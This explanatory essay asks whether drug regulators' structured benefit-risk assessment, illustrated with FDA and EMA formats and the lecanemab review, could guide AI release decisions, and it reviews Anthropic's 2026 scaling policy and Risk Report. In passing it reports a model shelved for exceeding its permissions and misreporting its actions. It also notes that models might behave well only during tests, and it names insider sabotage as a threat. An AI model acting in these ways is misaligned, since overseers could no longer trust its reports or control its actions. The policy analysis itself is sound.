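# Structured benefit-risk assessment as a template for AI deployment decisions

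## Why judge an AI release the way a new drug is judged?

Drug regulators use structured benefit-risk assessment to decide whether a company may sell a medicine. For every drug, reviewers follow the same format: they write down what the drug does for patients, what harm it does and how sure they are of each, and then explain why the benefits do or don't outweigh the risks. In recent years some scientists, officials and policy institutes have suggested treating the most capable AI systems similarly, but most of them focused on the regulator's power to stop a sale and said less about the reasoning behind the decision.

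Nobody can prove that a drug or a general-purpose AI model is harmless. A rule like "release it only if it is safe" therefore gives no guidance until somebody says what counts as safe enough, which drug regulators have had to work out.

### How a drug reaches the market

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new drugs can be sold in the United States, and the European Medicines Agency does a similar job in Europe. A company tests a promising drug on animals and then on people, in trials that the regulator can follow more or less as they happen. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the usual sequence. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity in people who do not have the disease, and Phase II and III trials look at safety and efficacy in people who do. The company then submits an application containing the results, manufacturing data and its proposed label.

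*Benefit–Risk Assessment in the Regulation of Pharmaceuticals* (Technology and Society, 2026), by Sara Eggers, a decision scientist who used to direct the decision-support staff at the FDA's drug centre, describes how the agency reviews a new drug. The company's application runs to terabytes. Reviewers from ten or more disciplines examine it, rerun the company's analyses and make recommendations from the perspective of their own fields. The agency may also consult an outside advisory committee. One senior official, usually the head or deputy head of the relevant clinical office, then decides, typically within six to twelve months. The official either approves the drug or tells the company which deficiencies prevent approval.

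US law requires a new drug to be both effective and safe. For effectiveness, the statute calls for "substantial evidence" that the drug does what its label claims under the conditions of use on the label. It does not define "safe". Since almost every drug carries some chance of harm, the FDA reads the word to mean that the benefits outweigh the risks. Approval therefore depends on a benefit-risk assessment, a reasoned judgment about whether a product's benefits outweigh its risks under stated conditions of use, given the uncertainties in both.

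Approval depends heavily on those conditions. A regulator approves a drug for an indication, meaning a particular condition and group of patients. It also weighs the drug against a comparator, which may be a placebo or a treatment those patients already have. The same drug with the same side effects can pass for one indication and fail for another. Eggers gives the example of ibalizumab, which the FDA approved in March 2018 for adults whose HIV resists multiple drugs. Most people with HIV can manage the infection with existing treatments, but this small group could not, so the FDA accepted more uncertainty than it generally would for a drug aimed at everyone with HIV.

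The FDA also keeps authority over a drug after approving it. It can require precautions (women taking one acne medicine that can harm a fetus must have a pregnancy test every month), order further trials, and take the drug off the market. Makena, a drug to prevent repeated preterm birth, got a faster type of approval in 2011 based on a stand-in measure of benefit. It left the market in 2023 because follow-up evidence did not confirm that it helped. Oversight after approval works less well than the review before it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of 85 follow-up studies that companies owed on drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of those commitments.

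### What an AI release decision is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, as OpenAI's GPT-4 was in 2023. Carpenter and Ezell add that such models are expensive to develop, that people can use the same abilities for good or harm, and that the risks can extend well beyond the individual user.

A company that has trained an AI model has to decide who can use it. It can keep the model for its own staff, or choose a restricted release, which gives the model only to selected users or under special conditions. In a general release, anyone can use the model through an app or a paid API, but the model stays on computers the company controls, so the company can still change it or switch it off. With open weights, the company publishes the model's parameters, so anyone can download and run a copy, and nobody can recall the copies.

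Restricted release has a rough counterpart in medicine, since the FDA lets some patients with serious unmet needs take unapproved drugs. Open weights have no close counterpart that I know of in drug regulation, where withdrawal is always possible. Internal use also differs, because a drug that fails in development sits on a shelf and is unlikely to hurt anyone, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, whereas someone can steal an unreleased model's weights.

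Developers mostly decide alone whether to release an AI model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that the company spent well over six months on GPT-4 between the end of training and release, partly to decide what the standards would be, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. More recently, OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after testing it. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved at sustained, difficult tasks but fell short on keeping within its permissions and reporting what it had done, according to the Chinese news site IT之家, in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). In both cases, OpenAI set the standards and judged whether the model met them. The European Union's AI Act does require assessments before deployment for uses it classes as high-risk.

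### How the proposal developed

In "An FDA for Algorithms" (2016), Andrew Tutt argued that complex drugs resemble black-box algorithms, and that the crises the FDA has faced resemble those that dangerous algorithms could cause.

The best-known discussion of the idea in Congress took place on 16 May 2023, the day Altman testified. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for two or three concrete rules. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor, first proposed a safety review before widespread deployment, similar to the FDA's, and then an agency that could monitor products after release and recall them. In written answers the following month, *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) asked for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" for large-scale deployment, "balancing risks and benefits". In a process he compared to clinical trials, companies would submit a safety case, a structured,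 evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Outside experts would evaluate it and could demand more data. Small research releases would need little more than registration.

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson quickly criticized the licensing idea as a recipe for technological stagnation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) instead examined the FDA's oversight for lessons that could apply to foundation models, the large general models that other companies build products on.

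The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, gathered former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists to examine the comparison between regulating drugs and regulating AI. The resulting report, *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), calls "an FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. It argues that the FDA's approach carries over best to a particular application, where someone can check whether the product works, and poorly to the underlying model, where nobody can list the possible harms in advance. The institute thought financial regulation might be a better guide for the underlying model.

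But the institute also made what I think is the best argument for weighing AI's benefits against its harms, as drug regulators do. AI will always do some harm, so the question has to be whether the benefits are larger. Policymakers had concentrated on harm and asked for very little evidence of benefit.

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a possible order under which future AI models would be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The order that President Trump signed in June did much less. Developers may volunteer to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). Under one clause, the section setting out this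 arrangement does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work helped found modern AI, said on a podcast on 6 October 2026 that AI should face at least the kind of requirement that new drugs do. A company can't put a new drug on the market without first convincing the FDA, which he estimated takes about a billion dollars' worth of work. He said his guess was that a year or two remained before matters got much worse. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he had come across the idea at a closed briefing for senators and liked that it moves the burden of proof onto the developer.

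Hinton does not want AI development to stop, because he thinks AI is too valuable to science, medicine and education. But as these outlets report his proposal, a company has to show only that its product is safe, and the benefits of a given model play no stated part in the decision about it. Marcus had asked for both benefits and risks to be considered.

### A licence and a way of weighing

"An FDA for AI" can mean a licensing system, in which a company may not release a model until a regulator agrees. Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation, and define it as the combined power to require tests and to use the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The phrase can also mean the written method by which reviewers weigh benefits against risks and give their reasons. Marcus combined the two meanings at the hearing when he said that a company should have to "make a safety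 case and say why the benefits outweigh the harms" to get its licence.

Licensing does not have to involve weighing benefits against risks. On the same day, Altman asked for an agency to license any effort above a certain level of capability, a set of tests that a model must pass before deployment, and independent auditors to confirm the results. Nothing in that scheme requires anyone to assess the model's benefits.

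The FDA reviewed drugs for decades without its present format for assessing benefits and risks. The United States introduced review before marketing in the 1930s and began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, but the FDA adopted its fixed Benefit-Risk Framework only in the mid-2010s, to make its decisions more consistent and its reasons clearer. I see no reason why an AI developer couldn't do the reverse and write this kind of assessment for its own board, with no regulator to review it. The AI Now Institute thought FDA-style documentation would be a large step even by itself, because keeping records makes a company examine its own practices and gives enforcement agencies information they can use later.

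Congress's decision about a licensing agency will not settle whether drug assessment can serve as a template for AI releases, because that is a question about the assessment method.

One drawback of adopting the method without the licensing requirement is that an AI developer would fill in the format with whatever evidence it had chosen to collect. Drug companies run their trials because they can't sell without them. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the expense of drug regulation lies in those experiments, and that companies do more testing than they otherwise would because the regulator's standard is likely to be higher than their own.

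### Where the comparison strains

Benefits are the least developed part of benefit-risk assessment for AI. A drug trial measures a defined outcome in defined patients, but there is no agreement on what efficacy means for AI. The people who benefit from an AI system may also be different from the people at risk. The AI Now Institute distinguishes a system's users, typically the organisations that buy it, from the subjects they use it on. With a drug, the person who takes it mostly gets both the relief and the side effects. Eggers mentions exceptions, such as vaccines that protect other people and opioids that reach people without a prescription. For AI, such effects on others could well make up most of the benefits and risks.

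A general-purpose model also has no indication, or stated use. At the 2023 hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses, which is quite close to how the FDA works. Senator Mazie Hirono objected that the same tool can write a joke or help with something like election fraud. Without a stated use, there is no patient group, and the comparator is hard to choose. It could be life without AI, last year's model or a competitor's. Other people can also change what a model can do by training it further or building software around it, and the evidence about the original may then no longer apply.

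Catastrophic risks are even harder to assess. Regulators know that many drugs strain the liver and how to measure the damage, and trials are usually large enough to estimate how often it occurs. Nobody has a comparable rate for the worst things a frontier model might do or help someone do, and some of those things may not have occurred to anyone yet. Testing may not solve this, because a model could learn in training to behave well during tests and differently afterwards. Carpenter and Ezell make all these points, but they also warn against imposing the strictest possible rule merely because someone can imagine the end of the world. A usable assessment would need to include catastrophic risk without letting it automatically decide every case.

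It is also unclear who should decide how much risk is acceptable. The FDA decides with a particular group of patients in mind, and since the early 2010s it has made a serious effort to ask patients which trade-offs they would accept. A frontier model exposes to risk many people who never use it and whom nobody has asked. At present, the company that stands to profit from a release would also write the assessment. Drug companies write much of the evidence too, but the FDA makes the decision, so we can't infer from its record how much the format would help when the developer decides.

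## How do drug regulators set out benefits, risks and uncertainty?

Drug regulators use short formats for benefit-risk assessment, which an AI company could copy as easily as another agency could. FDA reviewers fill in a small grid. EMA assessors fill in an effects table, which lists a drug's main good and bad effects and their measured sizes on one page, and write their reasoning around it. A value tree, a branching diagram of the outcomes that matter, helps people decide what to include in the grid or the table.

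### The FDA's grid

The grid has four rows and two columns, according to the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), the agency's guidance for drug companies. Reviewers write the evidence and its uncertainties in the first column, and their conclusions and the reasons for them in the second. The first two rows cover the disease and its existing treatments, and the last two cover the drug itself.

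| Row | What reviewers write about |
|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | Who has the disease, how it progresses, which aspects of it affect patients most |
| Current treatment options | How well existing treatments work, what side effects they have, which patients they fail |
| Benefit | What the drug does for patients, how large and lasting the effect is, who gains most, how good the trials were |
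| Risk and risk management | How severe, frequent and reversible the harms are, whether doctors can predict or prevent them, whether people might misuse the drug, how well the proposed safeguards are likely to work |

Under the grid, the reviewers write an overall conclusion that combines the rows.

Keeping evidence apart from conclusions lets a reader see where a disagreement lies. Two reviewers may agree that a trial shows a drug prevents one migraine a month, but disagree about whether that is worth a small risk of liver damage. Uncertainty belongs in every row, including the two about the disease. If doctors don't know how fast a rare disease progresses without treatment, they will struggle to tell whether a drug has slowed it.

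Some questions come up only when reviewers consider the rows together. Harms may appear within weeks while the benefits take years. The patients most likely to suffer a serious side effect may also be the most likely to benefit, if the same action of the drug causes both. A drug that helps only some patients is easier to accept if they can tell early whether it is working, because those it doesn't help can stop taking it.

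The conclusion also depends on the conditions the FDA can attach. When a drug has serious risks, reviewers can look for a lower dose that keeps most of the benefit, or for a narrower group of patients in whom the benefits outweigh the risks. In effect, reviewers judge the drug together with any warnings and precautions the agency will require.

Drug regulators weigh benefits against risks for the intended patients as a whole. The FDA may therefore refuse a drug that some patients would choose to take, typically because most patients would gain little from it and nobody can identify those who would gain more. For products such as vaccines and opioids, the FDA also considers the effects on other people.

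Congress made the framework compulsory in 2012 and specified that this does not change the criteria for approving a drug. Reviewers therefore use the framework to organise a judgment they already had to make. Anyone who borrows it for AI gets the layout but not the legal standard of proof that applies to drugs.

The review template that the FDA's drug centre introduced in 2019 places the grid in the executive summary. The agency publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves, so outsiders can read the reasoning.

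### What the FDA counts as uncertainty

The FDA names several kinds of uncertainty that can affect an assessment:

- Trial design. The trial may have left out important groups of patients, used a poor control group or measured an outcome that says little about how patients fare.
- Sampling error and bias. An estimate from a limited number of patients can be off by chance, and missing data or broken trial rules can push it in one direction.
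- Untested safeguards. A company may propose a precaution, such as regular monitoring, that no trial has tried, or one that worked in a trial but would be hard to carry out in an ordinary clinic.
- Real-world use that differs from the trials. Doctors may give the drug to sicker patients than the trial admitted, or watch them less closely.
- The disease itself, when scientists don't know how it develops or who is most at risk.
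- Combinations with other treatments, which can add to the benefit or cause new harm.
- Patients' own views, when nobody has asked them which benefits matter or which trade-offs they would accept.
- Manufacturing, when the company uses a new process.

Careful planning can reduce some uncertainty, but some appears only with the results, such as when a trial finds an unexpected side effect. When the agency has to decide, it often does not yet know how frequently a rare, serious harm occurs or whether the benefit lasts. Even where it accepts more uncertainty, as it did with ibalizumab, it requires substantial evidence that the drug works.

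Several items on the list would apply to an AI model with little rewording. For instance, a company's filters against misuse are an untested safeguard until outsiders have tried hard to bypass them. Sampling error is harder to apply, because someone must first run a trial and obtain an estimate.

### A value tree for one drug

Assessors have to choose which effects to include before they can fill in a table of effects, and they can do this with a value tree. *Benefit-risk balance for medicinal products* (2025), a report from CIOMS, an international council of medical organisations in Geneva, describes a value tree as a way to display a product's key benefits and risks for each indication.

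Take lecanemab, which the company Eisai sells as Leqembi. It is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. It can also cause swelling or small bleeds in the brain, which doctors see on scans and call amyloid-related imaging abnormalities, or ARIA. A tree based on the effects in the EMA's *Assessment report Leqembi* (2024) might start like this:

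- Benefits for people with early Alzheimer's disease
  - Slower loss of memory and everyday abilities
- Risks for the same people
  - Swelling in the brain
  - Small bleeds in the brain
  - Large brain haemorrhages
  - Seizures
  - Reactions to the infusion

Lecanemab reduces amyloid, but this isn't counted among its benefits. Patients can't feel amyloid, and the EMA's assessors found a poor correlation between how much of it the drug cleared and how patients fared. *A Structured Benefit-Risk Assessment Operating Model for Investigational Medicinal Products* (Sullivan, Zorenyi and colleagues, 2023) describes how the drug company AstraZeneca applies the FDA's test of how a patient feels, functions and survives. Under that test, a symptom can matter more than a laboratory measurement, even if the measurement was the trial's main result.

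The branches should not overlap, because an event that appears in two of them counts twice. With a heart drug, for example, a company could count a cerebral haemorrhage both as a cardiovascular event that the drug failed to prevent and as a severe bleed.

The next step is to shorten the list of effects. The EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2012) recommends keeping only those that make an appreciable difference to the balance, though it allows for starting with too many and dropping some later. Infusion reactions, which affected 26% of patients on lecanemab, are a good candidate for dropping because most were mild and the serious ones resolved within a week. Teams at AstraZeneca generally aim for no more than two or three key benefits and six to eight key risks.

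Each remaining branch then needs a measure. Eisai's trial measured memory and everyday abilities on the CDR-SB scale, which runs from 0 to 18. Higher scores mean greater impairment, according to the EMA's public overview of the drug.

### The European effects table

European regulators used to give very brief public reasons for approving a drug. *EMA experience on the use of the B/R to the effect table* (Kouroumalis, 2017) reproduces a 1995 statement on the cancer drug docetaxel, in which the EMA's committee said little more than that its members agreed the data were sufficient. The agency later set up its project on benefit-risk methods to make its reasoning more explicit.

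The project team adapted PrOACT-URL, a general checklist for making decisions, to medicines. Assessors state the problem, their objectives, the alternatives, the consequences of each, the trade-offs, the uncertainty, their risk tolerance and how the decision fits with similar ones. They record the consequences in the effects table. The EMA published its first effects table in June 2015, for lenvatinib, a thyroid cancer treatment.

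Each row of the table describes one effect, with the favourable effects above the unfavourable ones. The EMA's *Rapporteur day 80 critical assessment report* (2021), a template for assessors, has seven columns:

1. Effect: a short name that specialists will recognise.
2. Short description: a definition that other readers can understand. "Overall survival", for example, means the time from joining the trial to death from any cause.
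3. Unit: months, percent, points on a scale.
4. Treatment: the result in patients who took the drug, with a separate column for each dose if necessary.
5. Control: the result with the comparator.
6. Uncertainties and strength of evidence: a brief note on how far to trust the figures.
7. References: a pointer to the full discussion, which guards against oversimplification when somebody reads the table alone.

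The last column can also link a concern to a response. The EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2014) gives an example for the cancer drug vandetanib, in which the references beside the heart risks include a restriction of its use to patients with symptomatic and aggressive disease.

For marketing applications that started from January 2025, assessors use a newer template, the EMA's *CHMP assessment report* (2025), which merges the table's first three columns into one. The table should list fewer than ten effects, ideally fewer than seven, in order of importance, and may include only information discussed elsewhere in the report. Two committee members, the rapporteur and the co-rapporteur, lead each assessment. The rapporteur completes the table by day 80 of the procedure. Two days later, the co-rapporteur lists the effects they themselves consider important, as a check on the rapporteur's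 selection before the two versions are merged.

The newer template also keeps facts and judgments in different parts of the report. In the factual parts, assessors give effect sizes and confidence intervals, and they may not write that a trial "convincingly" showed something. They interpret the results later, in the parts on how important the effects are and how they balance.

The lenvatinib table in Kouroumalis shows a large benefit and large harms. Patients on the drug went a median of 18.3 months before their cancer progressed or they died, compared with 3.6 months on placebo. However, 42.9% of them developed severe high blood pressure, against 3.8% on placebo, and 2.3% died from side effects of the treatment, against none. For overall survival, the note matters more than the figure. Deaths were about 20% less frequent with lenvatinib, but the confidence interval included no difference,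 and patients had switched between the two groups during the trial, which makes the comparison less reliable. An assessor can conclude that the drug substantially delays the cancer's progression but cannot tell whether patients live longer.

### Lecanemab's table, read as an assessor would

Lecanemab was a much closer case. Eisai compared it with placebo for 18 months in one large trial. In July 2024 the EMA's medicines committee decided on the application with this table, which appears here without its reference column and with simpler wording:

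| Effect | Lecanemab (898 patients) | Placebo (897 patients) | Uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening on the CDR-SB scale after 18 months | 1.213 points | 1.663 points | The effect is small |
| Swelling in the brain (ARIA-E) | 12.6% | 1.7% | Consequences vary, and the long-term ones are not fully known |
| Bleeds in the brain seen on scans (ARIA-H) | 17.3% | 9.0% | Consequences vary, and the long-term ones are not fully known |
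| Intracerebral haemorrhage | 6 patients | 1 patient | No note |
| Seizures associated with ARIA, per patient-year | 0.003 | 0.001 | No note |

Both groups got worse, but patients on lecanemab got worse by 0.45 points less. The confidence interval ran from 0.23 to 0.67, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. However, the EMA's expert advisers put the smallest difference that matters at one point for mild cognitive impairment and one to two points for mild Alzheimer's disease, so by that measure the benefit was too small for patients to notice.

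The experts also doubted the estimate itself, and a note saying only that the effect is small would leave out their reasons. Some patients who did badly on lecanemab left the trial, which can make the remaining ones look healthier. When the EMA asked for an analysis that assumed the worst about everyone who dropped out, the difference shrank to 0.25 points. Infusion reactions may also have revealed who was getting the drug, which could have biased the CDR-SB score because it depends partly on what caregivers report.

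The harms are easier to see. For every 100 people treated, about 11 more had brain swelling than on placebo, and about 8 more had bleeds on their scans. Most of these people had no symptoms. Serious events were rare, and six haemorrhages against one on placebo are too few to estimate a rate with much confidence. The assessors were worried because bleeds can persist and swelling can recur, and nobody knew the effect over many years. They also doubted the safeguard, which was at least four brain scans per patient in 14 months. The experts thought many countries might not manage this, so the harms could be worse in ordinary practice than in the trial.

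The table lists some events twice, which the EMA's own rules warn against. Its figure for bleeds seen on scans includes large haemorrhages, which also have their own row.

The committee concluded by consensus that the benefit did not outweigh the risks, and recommended refusal.

Eisai asked for a re-examination and proposed a narrower indication. Some people carry two copies of a gene variant called ApoE4, which raises the risk of ARIA. They made up 16% of the patients on lecanemab and had 41% of the cases of brain swelling. The company proposed to leave them out, and in November 2024 the committee looked at the remaining patients from the same trial. These are the figures side by side:

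| Effect | All patients | Patients with at most one copy of ApoE4 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from placebo on the CDR-SB scale | 0.45 points | 0.54 points |
| Brain swelling, lecanemab against placebo | 12.6% against 1.7% | 8.9% against 1.3% |
| Brain swelling with symptoms, lecanemab | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| Small bleeds, lecanemab against placebo | 16.9% against 8.9% | 12.9% against 6.8% |
| Haemorrhage over 1 cm, lecanemab against placebo | 0.7% against 0.2% | 0.5% against 0.3% |

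This time the committee found the balance favourable. The harms had fallen, though they were still well above placebo. The benefit had grown slightly, but the new effects table lists the analysis as post hoc, meaning the company chose the group after seeing the results. A group chosen this way can look better than it is.

The larger change was in the committee's view of the benefit. In July it had called the effect small and below the threshold that matters. In November it said that threshold was still debated and gave weight to other analyses. By one model's estimate, the drug delayed decline by about six months. Several analyses suggested that it cut the risk of moving to the next stage of the disease by 34%. Eisai had also accepted more safeguards, including a controlled access programme and a study that would follow every patient treated in the EU.

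Sixteen committee members disagreed and published their reasons. They thought the benefit was as limited as before and pointed out that ARIA remained common. They wrote that a patient register might show what happened to people but would not lower anyone's risk. They were most worried about deaths. Three patients with brain swelling or bleeding had died in the trial's extension phase, and four more such deaths had been reported from ordinary use. Neither effects table has a row for deaths. In the main trial, there were six deaths from all causes on lecanemab and seven on placebo. Everyone in the extension was taking the drug, so there was no placebo figure to compare with the three deaths.

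The choice of rows also affected how far brain swelling appeared to fall. The July table counted all swelling, and the November table counted only swelling with symptoms. The figure fell from 12.6% to 1.6% between the tables, but the rate of all swelling fell only to 8.9%. The experts had also called the repeated scans a clear burden for patients, but in November the committee treated them as a feature of the treatment that patients could consider for themselves and left them out of the benefit-risk balance.

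Some figures in the November table are inconsistent. It lists a worsening of 1.151 points on lecanemab and 1.730 on placebo, a gap of 0.579, but states the difference as 0.535. In a question-and-answer document for the public, the EMA gives 1.22 and 1.75, which fit the stated difference.

The assessment continued after approval. The EMA's *Scientific conclusions and grounds for the variation* (2026) gives reasons for changing the terms of lecanemab's authorisation after a review of six more months of safety reports and other data on ARIA.

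### Why both agencies rely on judgment

The FDA calls its framework qualitative, and the EMA tells assessors in its 2021 template that a descriptive approach will generally be appropriate. A descriptive assessment can still be specific if the assessor ranks the effects by importance and then says how much of one they would give up for a gain in another.

The template gives the example of an invented cancer drug that extends survival by four months and raises the rate of severe side effects by 10 percentage points. The assessor writes that this much toxicity would require at least three extra months of survival, and that four months would probably justify even a 20-point rise. Readers can dispute those figures more easily than a statement that the balance is "clearly positive".

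Numerical weighting expresses such a trade-off as a calculation. Assessors score each effect on a scale from 0 (the worst realistic result) to 100 (the best), then divide 100 points of weight between the scales according to how much moving from worst to best on each would matter. Suppose a painkiller relieves pain in 60% of patients, against 30% on placebo, and causes serious bleeding in 4%, against 1%. If the relief scale runs from 0% to 100% and the bleeding scale from 10% down to 0%, the drug scores 60 on both, while placebo scores 30 on relief and 90 on bleeding. With 60 points of weight on relief and 40 on bleeding, the drug gets 60 overall and placebo gets 54. With the weights reversed, the drug still gets 60 but placebo gets 66.

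No trial can supply the weights for how much each outcome matters. Sullivan and colleagues know of no consensus on the best system for setting them, and they expect that outsiders may want independent experts or patient groups to do it instead of the company. AstraZeneca's own staff also found assigning numerical weights the biggest hurdle. According to the EMA's template, no quantitative method has yet emerged as the best. In many cases a quantitative model would add little, such as when a new drug is at least as good as the established treatment on every important outcome and assessors have nothing to trade off.

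Numbers can also make a guess look like a measurement. The EMA's project team made an example table for belimumab, a lupus drug, with a row for the potential to cause tumours and certain serious infections. The team scored this row by judgment, giving placebo 100, the low dose 90 and the high dose 0. It also compared the high dose with placebo while giving this row no weight, presumably to see what the other effects would support alone.

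Effort does not seem to be the main obstacle to modelling. The team built models with national assessors for five drugs under review, and each took less than a working day. It recommended full models mainly for difficult or contentious cases, where the balance could depend on how much weight people give each effect. Software can then test how much a weight must change to alter the answer. Lecanemab looks like such a case. The committee split over how much it matters to slow decline by half a point, and neither side's published reasons include how many brain haemorrhages it would accept in exchange.

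## Do AI companies weigh benefits against risks before release?

The large AI companies have written safety rules for their most capable models. Most of these rules set out what a company must do once a model becomes dangerous in a particular way, without considering how useful the model is. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also promised to explain publicly whether it thinks the benefits of its work justify the catastrophic risks.

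### Threshold rules and weighing rules

Under a threshold rule, a company names a dangerous ability in advance, along with the safeguards that a model with that ability needs. Suppose tests show that a new model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The company can't release the model until it can reliably block such requests and protect the model from theft, however much good the model might do. Once those safeguards are in place, the company may release it without anyone having to show that it has benefits.

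Under a weighing rule, the company estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards and decides whether the benefits justify it. It could then release a very useful model at a level of risk that would keep it from releasing a less useful one.

The FDA has a fixed requirement that a drug work, and it also weighs the drug's benefits against its risks. It would therefore reject a harmless drug that does nothing, whereas an AI model that does nothing useful would easily pass a rule that only sets a risk threshold.

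Threshold rules are easier for outsiders to check and harder to bend when a release is close, but somebody has to choose the threshold. Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". The acceptable level probably depends on the benefits, so even a threshold rule can involve an unwritten weighing of benefits against risks.

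Companies also change their thresholds. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard had to withstand, because the company judged that the threats did not warrant that protection. In 2026 Anthropic revised its thresholds for new biological weapons and for automated research. In his newsletter commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz expects any leading company to adjust or get around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would rather companies kept to their thresholds even then, because he thinks people in a rush to release a model will always find reasons to make an exception.

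### How Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy was a threshold rule. The company rewrote it in February 2026 and described the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic gives its main reason for changing its old policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The old policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

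The policy still contains thresholds. It names four abilities that call for stronger safeguards:

- helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon
- standing in for the few experts who could design new ones
- carrying out sabotage from inside an organisation that relies heavily on the model
- automating research, above all research on AI itself

For each one, Anthropic describes its own plans and, separately, what the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations amount to a strict threshold rule that doesn't consider benefits. A developer should make a strong argument that its models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, and ideally an outside body would judge whether the argument is good enough. Anthropic says that it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own, and it weighs benefits in its own decisions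 until other developers adopt the rule.

Anthropic makes firmer commitments in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. If it has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment depends on the benefits of going ahead.

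Otherwise, Anthropic weighs benefits against risks in its Risk Report, a periodic public document on catastrophic risk. The policy requires Anthropic to describe each threat, its evidence about what each model can do and tends to do, the safeguards and how well they work, and the risk that remains. Only one sentence covers the "risk-benefit determination", and it requires the company to explain whether, and if so why, it believes the benefits justify the risks. The policy doesn't define a benefit or require Anthropic to measure benefits. It requires a fuller analysis of them only if Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and defends its decision partly by pointing to the risks that other developers' models already pose.

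The timing also differs from drug approval. The FDA judges one drug for one use before the first sale, whereas Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and can release several models between one determination and the next. When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, the policy requires it to publish an analysis of the new model's risks, but not of its benefits.

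Anthropic's specialists draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and release. They pass their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only when the comparison with other developers' risks plays a major role in the decision.

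### What Anthropic counted as a benefit in February

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first under the new policy, covered the company's activities as a whole but focused mostly on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic concluded that its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because that work kept the company in a position to do several potentially beneficial things.

Anthropic's determination takes up two sentences near the end of the main text. The second begins with "while we believe" and has no main clause, though the summary at the front has a complete version. Economists usually use "cost-benefit test" to mean putting costs and benefits into a common unit and comparing them. Anthropic instead judged the risks to be low and then described some benefits.

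That description takes up about four pages, compared with 45 on the risk of sabotage by AI models. Anthropic lists three kinds of benefit. It puts extra effort into especially useful applications, such as science and health care. It develops safety practices and makes them cheap enough for competitors to copy. It also tells governments and the public what its models can do and how they might go wrong.

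The report gives examples of each, which would look like this in something close to the European effects table:

| Benefit | Size given | Comparator | What a drug assessor would still ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper access for nonprofits | 70–75% off two business plans | The normal price | How many use it, and what do they achieve with it? |
| Tools that connect Claude to scientific literature and data | More than 10,000 scientists in 28 days | None | Is their research faster or better? |
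| Safety methods for others to adopt | "Widely used", for some of them | None | How much risk do they remove? |
| Advice to policymakers | None | None | Which decisions came out differently? |
| Published research on AI's risks and effects | None | None | Who acted on it? |

Two of the five rows include a number, one for a price discount and one for 10,000 users, but neither measures an outcome. Those users could be benefiting a great deal from the tools or very little. Like the fall in amyloid with lecanemab, these figures describe something that might lead to a benefit.

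Anthropic chose a comparator in principle. It wrote that it would focus on its impact beyond that of the industry as a whole, so the comparison is with a world in which the other companies carry on and Anthropic is no longer among the leaders. This is reasonable, and stricter than counting everything people do with Claude. But the report does not apply the comparison to any example, and some of those scientists would presumably have used another company's model.

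The choice also removes what may be the largest benefit, customers' ordinary use of the model, which is where a drug assessor would start. Anthropic has published some figures on this elsewhere, in its *2026 Public Benefit Report*. The World Health Organization's Africa office uses Claude to write its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, a job that used to take up to a day. That example includes an effect, its size and a comparator. The company also says that security workers directed Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them, but doesn't say how many they would have found without it. Anthropic selected these successes, and nobody has weighed them against the risks.

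Anthropic was more open about uncertainty when discussing harm. It named several ways its work could speed up other developers, who may have weaker safeguards. They might train their models on Claude's outputs against its terms of service, learn from leaks, or benefit from the investment that Anthropic's success attracts. The company wrote that it isn't obvious whether faster progress makes the world safer or more dangerous. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and for laws to catch up, but it might also help democracies keep their lead over authoritarian states.

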